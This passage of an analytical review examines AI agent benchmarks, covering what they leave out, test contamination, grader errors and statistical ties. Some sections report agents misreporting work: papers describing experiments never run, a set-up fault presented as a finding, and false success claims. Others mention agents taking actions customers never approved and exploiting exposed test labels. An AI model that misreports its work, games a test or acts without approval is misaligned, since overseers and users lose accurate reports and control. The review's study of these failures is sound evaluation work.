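A better harness might have prevented some of this. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, an expert objects that the system lacked guardrails. Kirgis and colleagues had already rerun the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

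The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases could have affected the grades, but they can't easily explain unused budgets, papers over the page limit, or an agent that ignored its own reviewer. Having only two questions is a more serious limitation. The agent also had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed instead.

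Unlike InnovationEval, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agent started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because an agent trying to raise a score has more reason to exploit noise than one trying to convince a reviewer, but the two studies also used different models, harnesses and instructions.

Agents can misreport their work even when they have no metric to optimize. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to existing work, mostly in the natural sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers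 that contradicted its records.

### Deployment, upkeep and colleagues

MLE-bench grades a file of predictions, and nobody uses the model that produced them. At an AI company, much of the work starts after a model is built. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into over sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large GPU clusters working, and keeping a model available to its users.

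The staff rated how far AI has automated each task on the list, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human help). They call these estimates quite subjective, so the list can't replace tests.

Upkeep is hard to test, partly because the feedback is poor. A deployed model may become less accurate when it receives new kinds of data without anyone noticing, and the correct answers often arrive late or not at all. The alarm paper in the shadow evaluation was about this problem. A realistic test would have to run for weeks, with data that changes during that time.

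The tests also involve very little teamwork. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear measure of success. The agent in the shadow evaluation worked almost alone for six days. It never had to explain a delay to a colleague, settle a disagreement over shared GPUs or take over a half-finished project.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) came somewhat closer to ordinary working conditions by giving models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather the context they needed, and their results were judged by the standards applied to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% on average. This is a respectable score, but planning a project well doesn't show that a model can carry it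 out with other people.

### How much of AI research has a clear goal?

These omissions may matter less than they seem to. A lot of AI research consists of improving a number, such as training speed or error rate, and agents may speed up progress a great deal even if people still choose the goals. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible. They don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended, and they cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed metric.

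The strongest support for the reply comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark by two researchers who had also worked on MLE-bench. It separates choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) carries it out and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting pretraining data and pretraining language models. Each has a fixed goal and a budget of 40 H100 hours.

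Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to do the tasks with the same coding agent and budget. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human reference. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed to reach a score / GPU time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore beat the best human attempts, though by an uncertain margin. Its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

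The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, while their best results have improved more slowly.

An experiment with human researchers suggests the same thing. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

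The reply holds up well for tasks with a clear goal and quick feedback, but less well for inventing new methods, even when there is a metric. The agents in InnovationEval knew which scores they had to raise and had 75 times as much GPU time as those in TasteVal, but they achieved only a fraction of the human gain. The use of older models can't fully explain this, because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also fell short on InnovationEval, even though they had probably seen the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and such tasks probably suit agents better than searching for a new training technique.

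How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much of the work has a clear goal. Suppose a share p of research time goes to such work, agents make it s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do half of research work (p = 0.5) 1.8 times faster (s = 1.8, METR's figure), research as a whole would go about 1.3 times faster. Even if they did that half instantly, research would only go twice as fast. If p were 90%, doing that share instantly would make research ten times faster, and what ML engineering benchmarks leave out would matter much less for forecasts of AI progress.

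## What do general-purpose benchmarks leave out?

A high score on AgentBench or GAIA is weak evidence that an agent can do technical work, because the tasks lack most of what makes such work difficult. The tasks are short. Liu and colleagues estimate that an AgentBench problem takes 5 to 50 turns, and people answered even the hardest GAIA questions in less than 20 minutes on average. Nearly all the tasks have one right result. None involves an experiment whose outcome varies by chance, so an agent never has to decide whether a gain from 81% to 82% is a real improvement or luck.

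General-purpose benchmarks also give the agent no budget to manage, apart from AgentBench's limit on turns. Agents can be bad at managing one. In the shadow evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half its model budget unspent, even though it could monitor its spending and the researchers had encouraged it to use the whole budget, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary.

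### A right answer and a faulty experiment

Suppose a manufacturer has a file on 10,000 machine parts, 200 of which failed within a year. A GAIA-style question might be what percentage of one supplier's parts failed, to one decimal place. The agent loads the file, selects that supplier's parts, divides the number that failed by the total and answers 2.7, which matches the answer key.

Then the manufacturer asks the same agent for a model that predicts which new parts will fail. Failures are rare, so the agent repeats each failed part's record until it appears 49 times, which gives 9,800 records of failures to match the 9,800 parts that worked. This is a common technique, but the agent uses it before splitting the data. It then shuffles all the records and sets aside 20% of them as test data, so copies of the same record end up in both the training and the test data. A failed part in the test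 data would be absent from the training data only if its 48 other copies were all in the test data too, and the chance of that is 0.2^48, which is practically zero.

A model that has memorized the 200 failures will therefore recognize almost every failure in the test. The agent might report that its model catches 99% of failures when it would catch only 40% of failures in new parts. The agent should have split the data first and then copied failures only within the training data. The GAIA-style question uses the same file and software, but it couldn't reveal this weakness because the agent can answer it without considering parts that aren't in the file.

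An agent can also get full credit for a question it answered with a bad method. If the agent had selected the wrong supplier and happened to get 2.7, its answer would still have been marked correct. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA doesn't grade the steps behind an answer, because several routes can be correct and they saw no simple way to grade them all. They expected few lucky answers, since it is harder to hit an exact number by accident than to pick the right option out of four. That expectation is reasonable for GAIA, but in machine learning a faulty method often produces a better score than a sound one.

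Agents do make this kind of mistake. In the first release of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, one agent had to fit curves to the peaks in a scientific measurement. The fitting software ran without an error but returned nonsense, including negative heights and extremely wide peaks. The agent said it was doing a sanity check and accepted the numbers.

### Machine learning and science in the terminal

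Terminal-Bench covers some of this technical work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* explains that each task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, tests that check the result, and a reference solution. Some tasks require the agent to train a model.

Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench has 74 tasks in seven domains, and some of its environments include GPUs. The agent may have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, a musical score or a trained machine-learning model. When the agent finishes, the system copies its files into a separate environment and tests them there. In the machine-parts example, a grader like this could run the agent's model on parts the agent had never seen instead of relying on the 99% in its report.

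The harder tasks also separate models that looked similar on the previous version:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at its release was 34.4%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was low by design, because the developers had asked contributors for tasks of which the best models would solve at most 30%. It therefore doesn't mean that agents can do only a third of the useful work in a terminal.

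The next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, about 8 points above Claude Opus 5. Some of the rise in scores since version 3.0 may come from the changes to the benchmark. Because the leading models now rarely run out of time, the scores are less noisy, but the benchmark hardly tests whether an agent can plan around a deadline.

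A general-purpose benchmark's headline score is an average over all its domains, and machine learning is only one of them, so an agent could fail every task that involves training a model and still do well overall. *TerminalWorld* also argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not show that an agent is good at routine jobs.

Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, takes its tasks from scientists' own work. The tasks cover areas including statistical inference, image reconstruction, sensor calibration and scientific machine learning. Of the 920 tasks proposed for the first version, reviewers approved 464 for development and eventually accepted 70. Claude Opus 5 had the best score at release, 30.0% over three runs of each task. Anthropic later reported 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1.

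The benchmark's developers want agents to take over long technical procedures so that scientists have more time to choose questions, form hypotheses and interpret results. The benchmark includes only tasks that a program can check, so it mostly leaves out those three activities, as does MLE-bench.

### Customers and company rules

GAIA's questions are also much more precise than ordinary requests. One shows a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard. It specifies the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, and requires the answer to be a plus or minus sign followed by a number with one decimal place. A user would probably just ask whether the ice cream is unusually rich. Mialon and colleagues concede that such details make some questions unnatural, but needed them to guarantee a single correct answer.

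The agent in GAIA also has no company rules to follow. Gaia2 added actions and unclear requests, but τ-bench, from the customer-service firm Sierra, focuses on company rules. In the original version (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024, *τ-bench*), the agent works for an online shop or an airline, with a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction the agent can't see, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

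In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Under the shop's policy, she can return items from a delivered order or exchange them, but not both. She wants whichever option saves her more money, and asks how much each would save. The agent passes only if it returns the water bottle, makes no other change to the database, and mentions both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

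This grader is automatic, like GAIA's, even though the conversation can go in many directions. To make that work, Yao and colleagues had to write each customer's instruction so that only one final database was possible. They looked for faulty tasks by running an agent more than 40 times on each of the shop's 115 tasks and inspecting the ones it rarely or never solved. But an agent that returned the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass, because the final database would be the same.

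A company also needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeed, then

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, whereas the pass@k used with MLE-bench requires only one success among k attempts. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

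Leading models now solve over 80% of the tasks in the benchmark's older settings (the shop, the airline and a phone company). The tasks have been repaired several times, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that some are still impossible or have no fixed right outcome.

In March 2026, Sierra added a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 internal documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that a task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt. Even when agents received the right documents directly, the best score was about 40%. GAIA largely tests finding information, and this result suggests that agents often go wrong after they have found it.

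GPT-5.5 later raised the best first-attempt score to 37.4%, but its pass^4 was 20.6%. Many models took the correct actions and then added one that the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card. GAIA doesn't penalize such extra actions, because an agent there can only answer.

The same jobs are even harder when agents have to handle speech. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* compares agents that communicate in text with agents that talk to simulated callers. Text agents that reason before replying completed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% when callers interrupted them and the line was noisy. A misheard letter in a name or email address often kept the agent from confirming the caller's identity, so the whole task failed.

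### Hours of work on a computer

Many office jobs consist of moving between applications with a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks of this kind in real operating systems and uses scripts to check the results. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a best score of 90.2% on the corrected version of the test, and Claude Fable 5 on its own had reached 86.0%.

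Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026 and has much longer tasks. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours per task, over five times as long as people took on the hardest GAIA questions. The grader makes an average of 27 checks per task and produces two scores. The binary score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks it passed.

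Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 first, with a binary score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. Since completed tasks count as 100% in the partial score, the agent must have averaged about 60% on the tasks it didn't complete. GAIA's grading would have given no credit for that partial work.

OpenAI's September announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, less than half the time a skilled person needs. This is probably a partial score, because it is far above the binary scores of other recent models.

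In the developers' first tests of OSWorld 2.0, agents failed mostly because they lost track of a requirement, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, or didn't check their work, and seldom because they couldn't click the right button or write code. An agent has far fewer chances to make these mistakes in a GAIA question that takes a person ten minutes.

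Agents are improving quickly on longer jobs too. The Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which came out two months later.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

All the tests discussed so far, apart from the Remote Labor Index, rely mainly on automatic checks. A script can confirm that a chart contains the right data, but not that the chart is clear. In October 2026, Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's tasks and judged the results by the standards for human work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account,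 and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

On average, the work of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. Hong and colleagues don't interpret this as 65% of the way to automation, partly because the models may have satisfied the easier items. If a person had submitted the results, Hong and colleagues would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision. On a list of 20 equally weighted items, a score of 65% would leave seven problems that somebody would have to find and then fix.

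The failures included bad experiments as well as bad design. GPT-6 Astra was assigned a pilot study of other models, but it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Much as in the invented case of the machine parts, the agent treated a fault in its own set-up as a result. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one.

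The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch now partly automates that task, and Hong and colleagues removed it from the test. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what models still can't do, but it also lowers the average, so the 65% average understates how much of Epoch's routine work a model can handle.

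The trial's eleven tasks, all from one organization, are a small sample for a benchmark. A different employer might have accepted some of the work that Epoch would have sent back. With only one attempt per task, luck could also have affected the results.

### The case for short answers

Those limits are a good argument for GAIA's approach. Mialon and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run and get the same result. They argued that people become less able to grade answers as tasks get harder, and that a model can't reliably judge a model stronger than itself. Short factual answers avoid both problems.

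GAIA lets agents use any tools they like, partly to avoid a weakness of closed sets of environments such as AgentBench's, where a high score may show only that an agent has learned to use those particular tools. AgentRL's success in training models in AgentBench's own environments shows that this concern was justified.

Cheap tests can also be enough to rank models. The two leaders in Epoch's trial were already near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place, and 166 for Fable 5.1. Someone who only wanted to know which models were strongest would have learned little more from the trial's 11 tasks.

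Newer benchmarks can be graded automatically without relying on short answers. τ-bench compares databases and Terminal-Bench tests files, so nobody has to read the agent's work. The main effort is in writing tasks with results that a program can check. Terminal-Bench-Science kept fewer than one in ten of the proposals it received, whereas GAIA's annotators could write and check a question in about two hours.

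GAIA's grading is simple, but its scores are harder to compare than they seem because they depend partly on the harness. In the tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, changing the harness nearly halved one model's score.

The bigger problem is that GAIA's answers are always a number or a few words, even though its questions cover a wide range of topics and tools. By June 2026, the best system had matched people on GAIA. That system included GPT-5, yet in March the newer GPT-5.2 had failed about three-quarters of Sierra's banking tasks, where it had to apply a company's rules and make the right changes. The comparison isn't exact, because the GAIA system combined several models, but the gap is large enough that it's unsafe to infer one ability from the other.

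The defence therefore works for ranking systems whose scores are still far enough apart, but not for deciding whether an assistant can do a job unsupervised. Mialon and colleagues called GAIA only a first step towards estimating the potential of AI assistants. They also noted that a system with a 1% error rate may still need human supervision, unlike one that makes no errors. For work such as Epoch's, finding out whether a system needs supervision means judging the finished product.

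## How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores are good enough to show large differences between agents, but a difference of a few points may not reflect a real difference in ability. An agent may have seen the answers before, the grader may make mistakes, or the best agents may score too close together for the test to rank them.

### Contamination in MLE-bench

Every competition in MLE-bench is public, and so are many winners' explanations of how they won. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on this material, including the data in the test sets. A program can detect copied code fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has learned which strategy won.

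Chan and colleagues therefore ran two tests on GPT-4o. The first measured how familiar the model's base version was with each competition. A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text the model saw in training. For a document with n tokens,

familiarity = (1/n) × sum over tokens of P(token | all earlier tokens)

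GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition was calculated for the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners typically write. No link was found between this familiarity and GPT-4o's performance in the competition.

For the second test, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognize, removing their names and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals on 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

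These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a modest effect. The standard errors of the two medal rates are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. Recognizing the competitions could have added up to 2.4 points to GPT-4o's score, more than a quarter of it. A model might also recognize a dataset from its column names, whatever the description says.

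The tests also can't rule out that later models benefit from memorization, and Chan and colleagues "make no guarantees about future models." GPT-4o may have been too weak to use what it had memorized, while a stronger model could recall a winning strategy and carry it out. Newer models have probably also trained on two more years of public material, including MLE-bench's repository. The agents that now win medals in 70% of the competitions use these newer models.

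*AutoMind* (2025), which describes a data-science agent, adds two recent competitions to its evaluation because most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023. In the original MLE-bench experiments, all the models struggled with competitions from after 2022. This pattern could result from contamination or from the newer competitions being harder.

A cleaner test uses competitions that began after the models' pretraining cutoffs. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) does this with ten open models and four Kaggle competitions on tabular data, the earliest from late October 2025. The agents also had no internet access. These conditions rule out most contamination, but several of the models came out in December 2025 and could have seen newer material in later stages of training.

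Pinchuk's results don't show how much contamination inflates MLE-bench scores, because the same agents didn't attempt older competitions. The agents also had only 4 to 20 minutes per run. The four competitions will soon be too old to rule out contamination, but the full test costs only about $10, so developers could afford to repeat it with newer competitions.

Contamination matters less when comparing two harnesses that use the same model, since both start with the same knowledge. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests an agent on another set of Kaggle competitions, relies on such comparisons. It recommends reading the scores as performance given what the model already knows, because they don't measure how well an agent solves each task from scratch.

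### GAIA answers on the web

MLE-bench runs offline, so an agent can't look up a solution during the test. GAIA agents usually need the web, where they can find the answers to the public questions.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its evaluation of Leni, a commercial agent for office work, on 165 of those questions. The developers searched the agent's records for signs of it and estimated how much it could have affected the score. They also found two GAIA questions that had accidentally entered their training data when people testing the product typed them in.

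As a simpler safeguard, *MCP-Flow* (2025) removes the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from the agent's searches (Hugging Face is the website that hosts GAIA). This prevents the most obvious lookups, but an agent could still search for a question's wording and find a copy elsewhere.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the effect on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to about 24% of the questions online. It got 97.5% right in the main group of these questions, compared with 84.4% when its searches returned links to benchmark-related sites but it didn't open a page with the question or its answer.

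If the questions were equally hard and every answer the agent found helped equally, finding answers would have raised its overall score by about 3 points (0.24 × 13.1). Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% across the six sets. The figure for GAIA could be higher or lower, because medical exam questions appear on many websites, while GAIA's public answers are mostly in one well-known dataset. A weak agent can also gain more from looking up answers than one that already answers most questions correctly.

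The best protection is to use the 300 questions whose answers Mialon and colleagues withhold, as the official leaderboard does. It is imperfect because the questions are public, and anyone patient enough could work out the answers.

Developers can also check whether their training data resembles GAIA. *WebAggregator* (2025) reports negligible similarity across 100,000 random pairs, each with one training question and one GAIA question. This is good evidence that the training set as a whole differs from GAIA, but a random sample of pairs could easily miss a few copied questions.

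### Agents trained on Kaggle competitions

Some developers now deliberately train agents on Kaggle competitions. This is a fair way to improve an agent, but the agent's test score is informative only if the test uses competitions it wasn't trained on.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 200 Kaggle tasks, 68 of them from MLE-bench. It uses 150 tasks for training and 50 for evaluation. Because the evaluation set has only 50 tasks, at least 18 of the MLE-bench competitions are probably in the training set. An agent that practiced on all the training tasks would see those competitions again in a full MLE-bench run.

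MLE-Dojo also replaces medals with its own version of the beat ratio:

HumanRank = 1 − (agent's rank / number of entries on the leaderboard)

MLE-Dojo scores an agent by the share of the leaderboard it outranks, averaged over the public and private leaderboards. Placing 120th out of 1,500 on a leaderboard, for example, gives 0.92. Any improvement in rank raises the score, which makes it useful for training. But the agent sees its score on the test data each time it submits, whereas in MLE-bench it learns only whether its file is valid. MLE-Dojo scores are therefore probably higher than they would be without that feedback.

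Practicing on real competitions is slow because every attempt involves training a model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SandMLE, a method that turns competitions into small artificial tasks. A language model moves the structure of a competition to a new subject, so that classifying animal photographs might become grading road damage. It then writes a program that generates 50 to 200 examples according to a hidden rule. The average time to run an agent's code fell from 196 seconds to 14.

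Zhou and colleagues made 848 training tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions. These were the 53 medium- and high-complexity ones and the seven meant for practice. They then tested the trained models on the 22 low-complexity competitions, which they had kept out of training:

| Model | Medal rate before training | Medal rate after training | Extra competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6% | 22.7% | 2 |
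| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 22.7% | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.6% | 27.3% | 3 |

Luck could explain gains of one to three competitions, and the largest model didn't improve in AIDE, a harness not used in training. The evidence from MLE-Dojo is somewhat better. On 62 of its tasks, the same model's average HumanRank rose from 29.1% to 38.6% in MLE-Dojo's own harness.

These models' scores on all 75 MLE-bench competitions would be much harder to interpret, because their training tasks came from 53 of those competitions. The problem is worse for AgentBench FC, because developers train models in the same environments that the test uses.

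### Errors in the graders

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions for a valid test into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks in 2025. Seven had flawed grading, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On some, agents could score points without doing the task.

MLE-bench and GAIA were among the ten, but AgentBench wasn't. MLE-bench met 22 of the 24 items that applied to it, and GAIA met 15 of 25. Both met every item about grading. GAIA lost points mostly because it has no standard harness, doesn't specify tool versions, and doesn't report statistical uncertainty.

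MLE-bench lost one of its two points because Chan and colleagues don't report how well a trivial agent would do. Some of the medals are now very easy to win, and an agent that submitted only the simplest standard model for each competition would show which ones.

Some of the auditors' other judgments are debatable. They gave GAIA no credit for preventing contamination, although Mialon and colleagues withhold most of the answers. They described GAIA's environment as static, although agents taking the test search the live web. They found no way for an agent to reach MLE-bench's test labels, but the official leaderboard now flags agents that exploited accidentally exposed labels.

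Grading errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, the test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke because websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. A GAIA question can break in the same way if the web page behind its answer changes.

A 2026 audit looked at individual passes instead of the design of the benchmarks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, accepted a pass only if it met four conditions:

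- Running the grader again gave the same result.
- The agent's records showed how it had worked out its answer.
- Its final report didn't make a serious false claim of success.
- It got a consistent result when it repeated the task five times.

Only 22.6% of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, met all four conditions, compared with 42.2% of 180 passes on Terminal-Bench.

An agent can solve a task correctly and still fail the audit because it fails the same task on another attempt, so these figures don't mean that the graders were wrong about most passes. Inconsistency across attempts was the most common problem on Terminal-Bench. Sediqin and colleagues didn't examine MLE-bench or GAIA, though GAIA also allows unearned passes because it grades only the answer.

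### When the best agents tie

Even a benchmark with a perfect grader and no contamination may be unable to rank the best agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) starts with 57 model cards, the documents that AI companies publish with new models, for flagship models that seven companies released between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with results for the company's previous flagship, meaning that they used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness.

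The last of these model cards to include SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, came out in April 2026. At that time, the ten best agents on its leaderboard solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks. Many tasks remained unsolved, but the scores were too close to rank the agents. Companies also drop benchmarks for other reasons, such as contamination, so the model cards alone don't show that companies dropped this one because the scores were too close.

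To find out which agents a benchmark can tell apart, Dong and colleagues sort them into tiers:

1. For each pair of agents, they calculate the difference in results on every task, then divide the average difference by its standard error.
2. They repeatedly shuffle the agents' names within each task and record the largest ratio in each shuffle. This shows how big a difference luck can produce between equally good agents.
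3. They count a pair as different if its ratio is larger than the largest ratio in 95% of the shuffles. They then set aside the pairs that differ and repeat the test on the rest.
4. They go down the ranking from the top. When they reach an agent that is significantly worse than the best agent in the current tier, they start a new tier.

This method keeps the chance of putting any equally good agents in different tiers to about 5%. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier, and those on OSWorld-Verified formed two. On all three leaderboards, no agent was significantly better than the one just below it.

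The method can detect real differences. On SWE-bench Verified, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighboring scores was 1.4 points.

Grading errors are larger than that. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the median agent. Correcting the results reversed the order of eight of the 18 pairs of neighboring agents in the ranking that had different scores. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighboring agents was mostly due to chance.

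### Credit for beating the reference

More tasks or runs would reduce the noise, but pass/fail scoring also hides real differences between agents that all pass. Dong and colleagues show this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. The top ten agents formed three tiers when ranked by contest score, but all ten tied when a run counted as a pass if it matched the median human. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten that human, but pass/fail scoring gave them no credit for the margin.

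If an agent has to match the contest winner, the best recent models form two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 score zero on every task, so their scores are identical under this stricter standard.

The alternative is a graded score, which records how good each result is. For a positive quantity where higher is better, such as a speed-up, Dong and colleagues use

score = log(agent's result / baseline result) / log(reference result / baseline result)

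The baseline is a weak result that scores 0, and the reference is a strong human or expert result that scores 1. Suppose the baseline is 1, the reference is 2 and the agent reaches 4. The agent's score is log 4 / log 2 = 2, because it doubled the baseline twice and the reference doubled it once. Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that reached 2 and one that reached 4 would both pass.

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 1 to 2 earns the same credit as going from 2 to 4. If f(x) is the credit for multiplying the baseline by x, then f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with that property are multiples of the logarithm. The units also cancel in the ratio, so it doesn't matter whether a program's speed is measured per second or per minute.

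An invalid result, or one below the baseline, scores zero. The maximum score is 3, so an agent that reached 16 in the example would score 3 instead of 4. This keeps one unusually high result from dominating the average. Dong and colleagues report cost separately.

Many Kaggle metrics have no natural zero, so their ratios don't mean much. The score in the molecule competition is itself a logarithm and can be negative. For such metrics, Dong and colleagues use a linear version with the same limits:

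score = (agent's result − baseline result) / (reference result − baseline result)

On MLE-bench, the baseline is the median human submission and the reference is a gold medal. If the median accuracy is 80% and gold requires 90%, an agent with 88% scores 0.8 and one with 95% scores 1.5. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign.

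### Why graded scoring didn't help MLE-bench

Dong and colleagues rescored existing runs on several benchmarks. The table shows how many tiers the top ten agents formed under each method (SWE-fficiency had only seven models). A higher number means a finer ranking:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
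| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

MLE-bench's medals separated the top agents into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into three. The paper's version of the saturation index rose from 0.10 to 0.73, so the top five agents became harder to tell apart.

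Dong and colleagues attribute this to extreme values in Kaggle metrics. In some competitions the median and the gold threshold are almost the same. If the median were 0.990 and the gold threshold 0.992, an agent with 0.996 would get the maximum score of 3 and one with 0.989 would get zero, although their models would be almost equally accurate. A few results like these can outweigh steadier differences on other tasks. Counting medals reduces this effect, because one competition can add only one medal to an agent's total.

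The case for graded scoring is good where most agents already meet the pass threshold, and the evidence for it comes mainly from ALE-Bench. MLE-bench hadn't reached that point in the runs that Dong and colleagues studied, but its ranking is still coarse. The ten agents fall into four tiers, so at least six of the nine neighboring pairs are tied, and the half-point differences among some of the leading agents of 2026 shouldn't be taken seriously.

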